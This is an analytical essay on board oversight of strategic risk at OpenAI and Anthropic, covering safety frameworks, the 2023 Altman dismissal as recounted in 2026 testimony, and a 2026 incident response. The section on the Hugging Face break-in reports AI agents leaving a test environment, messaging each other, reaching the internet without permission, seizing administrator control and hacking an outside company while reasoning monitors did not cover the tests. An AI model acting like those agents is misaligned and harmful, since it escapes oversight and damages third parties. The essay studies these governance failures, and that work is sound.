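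SB 53 may also discourage companies from promising much. Developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, so each added commitment is another one they could be penalized for breaking. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new framework a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development if a model reaches the critical level in certain fields, and the new framework does not. OpenAI says the new framework meets baseline legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond them. Both accounts can be true, but the split leaves some of the commitments most relevant to strategic risk in the document with weaker legal backing.

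### Which events bring a matter to the directors

The table groups the published terms by the kind of event that might lead management to inform the directors. For Anthropic, it covers version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the trust's powers.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Staff notify internal teams and, where required, authorities. The SSC can demand a report. | Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. Reports about the responsible executive can go to directors. |
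| Capability threshold | A report goes to the internal advisory group. The SSC can review what follows. | Executives share their decision and the report with the board and the LTBT. |
| Release | The SSC has an approval right on safety and security and can halt the release. | Executives decide, then inform the board and the LTBT before going ahead. |
| Training run | The SSC's approval is needed only if the run counts as a safety and security matter. | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions. |
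| Spending | No specific rule beyond the company board's general powers. | No specific rule, but the LTBT gets advance notice of certain key actions. |
| Race strategy | No specific rule. | The board approves changes to the safety policy, and the LTBT advises. |

These terms only partly support the sceptics' view that boards process reports about incidents and individual models. They provide most clearly for telling directors about tests and releases of individual models. They provide less clearly for reporting incidents than the sceptics might expect, although a board can receive incident metrics every month without any published rule requiring them.

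Capability tests also come after some strategic choices have been made. A developer can't test a model until it has trained at least part of it, and by then it has bought the computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 shows commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing. Directors presumably approved at least the largest contracts, since boards normally approve major spending. But the safety policy doesn't give them a report at that stage like the one they receive before a release. They could examine the cost of the chips thoroughly without discussing what kind of model the chips would make possible.

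Competition can also change a safety decision without a vote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that several developers measure risk relative to what their competitors' models can do. Meta's framework, for instance, applies its strictest measures to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival has released a similar model, the same test result may no longer prevent a launch, and a director who sees only whether the model passed would miss the change. If every company follows such a rule, their combined danger can grow while each stays within its limits.

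OpenAI's charter, which the memorandum requires the company to publish, includes a commitment about racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If another safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help. To keep that promise, its directors would need regular estimates of how close rivals were and a judgment of which ones deserved help. Neither the memorandum nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns anyone to provide these estimates or judgments.

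The Foundation's board has a Mission & Strategy Committee that could ask for such estimates. The memorandum gives the committee no specific powers, but its members must be available twice a year if California's attorney general calls a meeting to discuss OpenAI's operations and progress towards its mission. These may be the only meetings for which a published rule requires OpenAI's directors to be ready to discuss the company's direction as a whole.

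## The OpenAI board crisis of 2023, as told under oath in 2026

OpenAI wrote most of these rules after November 2023, when its directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and had to take him back five days later. The board said little at the time except that he had not been consistently candid with it. A fuller account came out in April and May 2026, when a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission for profit. Musk's lawyers asked former directors how Altman had treated them.

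The directors' sworn answers are unusually detailed evidence of what a frontier AI developer's board knew before major events. But the lawyers chose their questions to win a case about a charity, and the public has seen much of the testimony only in excerpts that reporters selected.

The main witnesses also had something at stake. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two outside directors who voted for the dismissal, left the board when Altman returned. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, also voted for the dismissal. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified in October 2025, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, according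 to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Altman was defending his job, because Musk wanted the court to remove him.

### ChatGPT's release

Toner testified that she learned of OpenAI's November 2022 release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). A Business Insider report reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a different but compatible version, in which an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Management did not tell her in either version. She had also mentioned Twitter in an earlier interview, which was not under oath (Fortune, 2024).

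Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern", and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally.

The "board" in this testimony must mean the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and helped run the company. According to Toner's deposition, the outside directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a more powerful model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022. They therefore knew roughly what OpenAI could build, but not what it was about to release.

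Board members may also have missed an argument about racing competitors. In text messages from 2022, Sutskever complained that OpenAI was not doing enough to hurt Stability AI, a rival that published its models openly. Murati, the chief technology officer, also wanted to reach as many people as possible and keep OpenAI's lead, but she objected to rushing out a model within a couple of weeks in response to Stability's upcoming release of a similar one. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes these messages from the court file, along with a filing in which Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue before it would invest another $10 billion. Negotiations over that money began a few months before ChatGPT's release. No witness in the published excerpts describes the full board discussing any of this in connection with the launch.

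ChatGPT's release therefore fails all four tests of strategic oversight. The outside directors did not know about it beforehand, and nobody offered them a choice between options such as a public launch and a small trial. They learned of it by chance, from Twitter or an employee. They had no proposal to refuse, and because the product was an immediate hit, withdrawing it would have been far harder than delaying it. In Altman's defence, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and he may not have expected it to matter much. That would make his silence easier to excuse, but it would also mean that OpenAI did not recognise one of its most important strategic decisions when it made it.

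The board did vote on large contracts. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zilis voted to approve Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The directors also considered buying energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both disclosed their interest and did not vote. Zilis still thought the proposal was a major bet on a speculative technology. The directors could at least question that bet because it came to them as a contract.

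### Disputes over safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint internal group, the deployment safety board, that reviewed new models before release. It was separate from the board of directors. McCauley testified that three episodes involving this group contributed to the dismissal.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the group had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. These details come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, rather than from testimony. But McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's claim about the three approvals was a factor.

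She also confirmed that Altman had not told the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the group's review. Microsoft may have run the test. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, mentions a lawyer's question about Microsoft testing a version of GPT-4 without the safety review. If this was the Indian test, the complaint against Altman was mainly that he did not tell the directors about it.

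The last episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need the group's review, and that this was untrue (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's. The mismatch alone could reflect a misunderstanding.

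It isn't clear that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer contended Altman had released the model without one. But Tokenfeed, a minor outlet, reports in *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* that Murati made sure the model went through the review anyway. Sutskever, who had cited the episode to the directors, testified that he did not know whether the review took place.

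All three disputes were about operational matters that directors can check. Toner eventually learned the truth about the enhancements, but a false statement can go uncorrected for months if nobody checks it. Even a genuine approval was limited evidence of safety. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said the group's methods only gradually became less slapdash.

### A contest for board seats

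The outside directors also tried to bring their own expertise onto the board. They considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, who is now on the Foundation's board. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people with backgrounds in commercial startups, and contributed heavily to the board's deadlock.

In April 2023 Altman suggested that another outside director, Adam D'Angelo, should leave because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose chatbot service Poe used models from OpenAI and its competitors. According to Toner, the directors had already agreed that a conflict would be excessive only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing frontier models. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's role as both customer and director was causing communication problems inside the company. That is a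 reasonable concern, but Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove someone who had become more active in overseeing them.

The directors also learned by chance, as they had with ChatGPT, that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. They found out because D'Angelo heard questions at a dinner about conflicts of interest in the fund and then asked about it.

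The dispute over seats worsened in October 2023, when Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman then misled another director about McCauley's views on removing Toner. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed she thought Toner should obviously go.

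### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman, but several of them left the board in quick succession. Toner said the events leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns. Sutskever seems to have kept those concerns from a friendly board because he did not expect it to act, whereas in Adams and Ferreira's model executives withhold information from strict boards.

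The outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear.

Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He claimed in the memo that Altman's previous employer, the startup incubator Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, citing a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever fully believed Murati, so he did not check with Lightcap or ask Kwon about the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. He suggested people the directors might talk to in the memo, but did not know whether anyone had done so. He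 testified that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, though nothing he had learned had changed his view.

Murati also spoke to the directors herself, and Toner called those conversations a significant factor in the decision. The directors now had criticism of Altman from two senior executives, but could not treat them as independent witnesses because one relied heavily on the other. Their accounts reached the board without going through the chief executive, but still came from within management. The directors also had their own experience of Altman, independent of the memo, including over ChatGPT and the startup fund.

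### Five days in November

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that on November 16, 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, and they announced the changes the next day.

That weekend the remaining directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the others as much more supportive, especially Toner. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles on a call, and the talks soon ended. A merger would have removed a major competitor and was a larger strategic choice than any release, but the directors apparently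 discussed it for only a day or two during an emergency.

Senior executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. On Sunday the board publicly stood by its decision. It then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

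Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman. More than 750 of them, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

D'Angelo kept his seat, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new directors included Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed him for the board. She recalled that Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Sutskever said he had no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the new directors lacked their predecessors'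 safety experience.

### Why the decision did not hold

The four directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and nobody stopped them from using it. But they could not make employees work for a different chief executive. Microsoft's offer made leaving much safer for employees, because they could keep their colleagues, their leader and a job. Each signature also made the threat to leave more believable and staying less attractive. Employees also had money to lose. During the crisis, Lightcap estimated that buying out their shares would cost at least $25 billion.

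People could sign the letter without trusting Altman. Campbell signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati thought OpenAI might fall apart, and Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the dismissal to save the company from destruction. All three could have agreed with the directors about Altman's faults and still wanted him back.

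The board's earlier strategic decisions had made this threat stronger. According to Musk's lawyers, the 2023 investment agreement expanded Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. If the staff had moved, Microsoft might have had both the people and much of the technology they needed to continue. Zilis, who had voted for the agreement, recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", and testified that the crisis changed her view of the deal. By approving the investment, the directors may have unknowingly given up some of their power to resist Microsoft later.

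Toner's reply to the executives was the board's only answer to a threat to destroy the company. Refusing to give in works only if directors are willing to lose the company, and Sutskever, one of the four, was not. Even if all four had refused, the same researchers might have continued their work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control, so the directors could have kept to their principle without slowing AI development at all.

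The directors also made their position worse by naming Murati as Altman's successor without securing her public support, and by giving the staff only a vague explanation. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, and that Murati did not see that her own support would help legitimise it. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. Yet she texted Altman that weekend that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". She testified that the board's process was not transparent and could not be trusted. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

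If the directors had consulted Microsoft and the staff first, Altman might have learned of the plan and organised resistance before the vote. Secrecy allowed them to take the decision, but it left them with few allies when they had to defend it. They might have done better to commission an independent investigation first, with Altman suspended or under strict reporting rules during it. They could then have chosen between dismissing him and keeping him on stricter terms. The published testimony does not show whether they considered such an investigation.

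### A strategic bet, a breach of procedure or a person's honesty

Toner listed four reasons for the dismissal: Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and his executives' concerns about his management. McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed. Three involved the deployment safety board, two involved board seats, and one was the release of ChatGPT. The complaint about ChatGPT was that Altman had not told the board, not that the launch was a mistake, and none of the six complaints was that OpenAI was moving too fast.

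The list may understate the directors' strategic concerns, because McCauley was answering a lawyer's questions, mostly with a simple yes. The judge had also told the lawyers not to turn the case into a trial about the dangers of AI. If the directors argued privately about the pace of development, the lawyers had little reason to ask about it.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board commissioned to review the events, also concluded that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, according to OpenAI's public summary in March 2024. It found that the decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary said they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry,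 warning to important stakeholders or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Zilis testified that she was very concerned that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

Half of the incidents on McCauley's list involved safety reviews. This can be reconciled with the finding on safety if the directors cared more about whether Altman was telling them the truth than about what the models might do. Murati's evidence supports this reading, since she said her concerns were about management and the chaos Altman created, not safety.

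Altman rejected the criticism of his character and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say so (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). The jury sided with him (KTVU, *Live updates*). But it was deciding Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors or whether they were right to dismiss him.

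The directors were mainly judging Altman's honesty, using breaches of procedure as evidence. That judgment still mattered for strategy, because directors who think a chief executive has misreported a committee's approval have good reason to doubt him on larger questions too. McCauley testified that they had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes were about to rise. But even after replacing him, they would have needed to reach their own view, with his successor, on how fast OpenAI should move.

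## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: how warnings travelled inside OpenAI

OpenAI's rebuilt board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) faced a severe challenge in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, and several warnings can be traced upward through the company to roughly where each one stopped.

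Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on August 26. The two documents describe in detail what the agents did but contain little about the people in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The report often shows that someone decided to carry on but seldom explains why.

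### Signs in May, June and early July

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent messaging other agents and accessing the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. Two OpenAI employees first publicly disclosed that the trouble had its origins on May 7 at a security conference on August 5, according to Fortune (2026).

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call linked it to a test of the agents' hacking skills and found that the agents were leaving messages for one another. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

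Another alert followed on July 5, after an internal service failed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the agents' messages or their significance. Yet one team had seen such messages in May, and the on-call staff had seen them eight days earlier.

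The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, staff linked it to the breach on July 20, and the company disclosed its part on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice what its agent was doing until after the FBI had been notified.

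Each decision to continue may have looked reasonable at the time. Suspicious activity is less alarming in a test of hacking skills than elsewhere, and the July 5 responders did fix what they found. But staff may also have grown used to such events, which Kaplan and Mikes warn about. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company.

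### The employees who wrote to executives

The New York Times reported on September 29 that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said the company added no new precautions. The article, which Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), draws on e-mails the Times had seen.

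By this account, the executives heard the employees and overruled them, although the headline says OpenAI ignored them. This makes the exchange more important for strategic risk, because the executives chose speed over monitoring and gave the release schedule as their reason.

OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to an automated summary attached to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). That reply doesn't specifically address the e-mails. The executives may also have had a better argument than the article conveys, because the tests measure how dangerous a model is, and delaying them means the company finds out later. The article doesn't establish that the e-mails were about the tests that later went wrong.

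However, OpenAI's own account supports the substance of the warning. The company already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious behaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests involved in the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had turned off some other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it could have monitored the agents without spoiling the measurement.

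Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. If the employees are right, the chief executive, on whom directors depend for much of their information, was hearing about security second-hand.

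The e-mails also show a gap in the legal protection for warnings. SB 53's system for passing anonymous reports to directors probably doesn't cover an employee who writes to an executive, so a warning the executive rejects may go no further.

### What an incident report would have left out

If management had put the events of early July into an ordinary board report, the entry might have read, "An internal service failed after agents in a test exploited a flaw in a supplier's software. Staff repaired the service, notified the supplier and resumed testing two days later. No customer data was affected." All of this would have been true. A careful director might have asked whether the repair was complete, and management would probably have said yes.

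The entry presents the event as a failed test environment, an operational problem with an engineering solution. It omits the strategic question of whether the company's schedule was moving faster than its ability to monitor its models. To see that question, a director would have needed to know that monitoring software existed but did not cover these tests, that employees had objected, and that executives had put the release date first. A count of incidents would leave out all of these facts because none of them is an incident.

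The hacking tests were the source of the danger, and finishing them quickly was part of the problem. A board that sees "all hacking tests finished on schedule" will normally take it as good news about safety, so speed was also easy to mistake for diligence.

A better measure was available in the rates at which agents probed the limits of their environment and shared data without permission. When OpenAI examined its records after the break-in, it found that both rates had risen during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Like the thinning of pipes at BP's refineries, this behaviour got worse before any accident. If directors had received the trend in June, they would have had a reason to ask whether training should slow down until monitoring improved. OpenAI seems to have calculated the trend only in hindsight, with monitors it had since improved for the purpose.

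OpenAI acknowledges that the behaviour also did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. If Ocasio is right about attention, an event that is hard to classify is less likely to reach a committee's agenda.

OpenAI has since changed the rule for its most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a sufficiently severe alert would have stopped it unless someone showed in time that the alert was false. Setting this seemingly operational rule meant deciding how many needless interruptions to accept to prevent one disaster, a kind of judgment the OECD assigns to boards. OpenAI has not said whether its directors approved the rule.

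### When the SSC and the board found out

The public record does not establish when OpenAI's management told the SSC or the full board about the break-in. It also contains nothing about whether any director knew about the signs in May, June or early July before the break-in.

The earliest dated evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was involved is from July 24, three days after the public disclosure. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune (2026), so the committee presumably knew about the break-in by then. The technical report says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response. It mentions the SSC only in a closing paragraph, which says that the investigation and repairs had gone through OpenAI's established safety governance and describes the committee's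 general role. That paragraph gives no dates and attributes no decision to the committee.

On September 9, Blumenthal asked when the committee had heard about the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company or the board had rejected any of its recommendations. He requested answers by September 24, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. Congressman Casar (2026) was already dissatisfied with the company's reply to an earlier letter. His unanswered questions included who had assessed the models' danger level under the Preparedness Framework, and when.

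The table shows the highest level at which published accounts place knowledge of each warning.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the break-in | Employees' e-mails about weak monitoring | Top executives |
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | One internal team |
| June 27 | Alert from a monitoring tool | On-call staff |
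| July 5 | Alert after a service failed | Leaders of the incident response, who did not know about the messages |
| July 19–20 | Alert that led staff to the break-in | Executive leadership |
| July 24 | Review of the break-in under way | The SSC |

The table suggests a damaging division of knowledge. Executives had received a general warning about monitoring, and lower-level staff had seen specific evidence that the warning was justified. No published account shows anyone connecting the two before July 19, but some people may have known more than the table suggests, because private briefings leave no public record.

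OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. The published outline mentions security, safety and research staff but, like the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, does not name any event that must be reported to the SSC.

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported on July 22 that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were joining OpenAI's boards. The company had almost certainly arranged the appointments before the break-in was disclosed on July 21, so they were not a response to it. Bank chief executives know a good deal about risk reporting, but they would probably need help to recognise an alarming pattern in a test of AI agents.

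### The restart on July 7

The decision to resume the tests was the last known chance to prevent the break-in, which makes it a useful case for the four questions about strategic oversight. No published account indicates that directors knew about it beforehand, which is unsurprising because boards are not expected to approve repairs to internal services. The board could reasonably have expected to hear about the earlier decision to prioritize the release schedule over better monitoring, but there is no sign that it did.

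OpenAI could have extended its existing monitoring to the tests first, run fewer agents at once, or left out the most capable model. Its account mentions only one other option, stopping the test, which the on-call staff considered unnecessary on June 27. OpenAI has not published any comparison between the drawbacks of a few weeks' delay and the risk of continuing.

Every known warning before July 16 came from OpenAI's own staff or systems. After the disclosure, the company asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their report is valuable independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but it gave directors no independent account of how managers had handled the warnings. OpenAI also limited the period the investigators could examine, which ran from July 7 to July 13 according to Fortune (2026) but began on June 26 according to Casar. Both versions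 of the period exclude the signs in May and the days after July 19 when executives learned what had happened.

A refusal by the SSC might not have been binding. Its clearest power is to halt a release, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee's right to approve safety and security actions might also cover the monitoring of internal tests, but it could have used that right only if someone had told it about an action that needed approval.

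OpenAI's directors could also have learned from an earlier incident, in which the company's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Fortune (2026). Employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. Blumenthal's letter cites researchers who believe the company knew about the site by June. If the researchers are right, management had evidence from outside its own systems before the July tests, but it is unknown whether the SSC also had it.

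### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to limit the danger. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and admits not asking the company for comment before publishing.

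Senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on separate subjects, such as cybersecurity and biological risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, and that the team still exists. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team any longer "holds the whole picture".

For directors, the reporting lines matter more than the name. Specialists who each cover one subject may produce better reports on it, and the SSC could still ask for an overall view from Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several fields. But a question such as whether the release schedule leaves enough time for monitoring spans several subjects. Each specialist could report that their own tests were complete, and the board would see satisfactory results. The break-in combined security failures with unwanted model behaviour, a mixture that OpenAI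 says takes several specialist teams to recognise. The company's plan to centralise incident response may help, but only once staff have recognised an incident.

According to Constantin, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. The timing doesn't show that the change weakened oversight, though making it within weeks of the break-in looks careless. Nothing published indicates whether the SSC reviewed the change.

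### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the incident; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

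Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was doing the work. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive message because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's e-mail, and reported it within minutes. The three also mention rumours that they had shared a "board-level memo", an accusation they say nobody had put to them.

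OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its information policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in, or disclose its specific reasons. Korbak said the company had told him orally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Companies need to protect confidential papers, including their boards', and directors would speak less freely if their memos circulated.

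The letter is especially valuable to the SSC because it reached the committee without going through the managers who had dismissed the writers. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, to make sure people can still monitor its models' reasoning, and to let safety staff raise concerns and work with outside experts under clear rules. They did not ask the committee to reinstate them. The request about monitoring is strategic. They argue that developers should not make changes that leave their models harder to monitor, even though such changes might make the models more capable. OpenAI had released one such model, Astra, the month before.

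The letter also contains one of the few signs that directors had discussed a question of this kind. Balesni says he was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives. If so, at least some directors were considering what OpenAI and its rivals should agree not to build. His account does not show whether the full board discussed the commitments or reached a decision.

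Even justified dismissals can discourage staff from using such a channel. If a colleague is escorted out of the building after talking to outside experts, and the company won't specify its reasons, an employee may decide to tell the board less as well. Less than three weeks before the dismissals, Altman had called giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, as Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with two other advocates for openness. The SSC could interview staff without managers present to find out whether they have become more reluctant to speak. It has not published a reply to the letter.

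### A strategic question in public, and in court

OpenAI eventually raised the strategic question itself. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that the company said on September 17 it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed" for much longer. The two employees had reportedly told executives something similar months earlier, but about OpenAI's own tests rather than the whole industry. Axios reported that in late July, the week after the disclosure, Altman had been in Washington to press for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model. Published accounts do not show whether the directors helped change the company's position.

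California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). To show that the attack was foreseeable, the alerts of June 27 and July 5 would help the state argue that OpenAI had notice of the danger, and the employees' e-mails would help it argue that executives did.

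The allegation concerns the company's safeguards, so the state may not need to prove what the directors knew. Shareholders suing over the board's oversight duty would have a harder task, because they would have to show that the directors themselves acted in bad faith. But California negotiated the memorandum that gives the SSC its powers, and it has an obvious interest in whether the committee had the information to use them. If the case reaches discovery, documents and sworn testimony could still reveal when directors first heard about the signs in May and June, much as Musk's lawsuit revealed how Toner had learned about ChatGPT.

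## Decisions in 2026 to release, restrict or slow down, and who made them

OpenAI's managers restarted their hacking tests in July and, as far as outsiders know, did not ask any director first. Few boards would expect a say in that, but most would expect one in whether to release the company's most capable model or slow down while rivals carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced decisions this important in 2026, and executives announced nearly all of them. Evidence of what directors and trustees did comes from a few press reports, the companies' own rules and the order of events.

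### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic was offering its Mythos model only to a limited number of organisations, for defensive cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Reading Anthropic's IPO Setup*, a blog post by Suzuki Shoten that summarises Reuters reports. Selling the model to everyone would have risked letting attackers use it to find security flaws too. Restricting it meant giving up sales, but Anthropic could probably afford that, since Reuters had just reported that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion.

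An unnamed source told the Financial Times that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had encouraged the restricted rollout. If the source is right, this is the clearest known case at either company of an oversight body influencing a strategic decision before the company carried it out. The trustees would also have been involved earlier than version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy required. That version had executives make a deployment decision and then share it with the trust.

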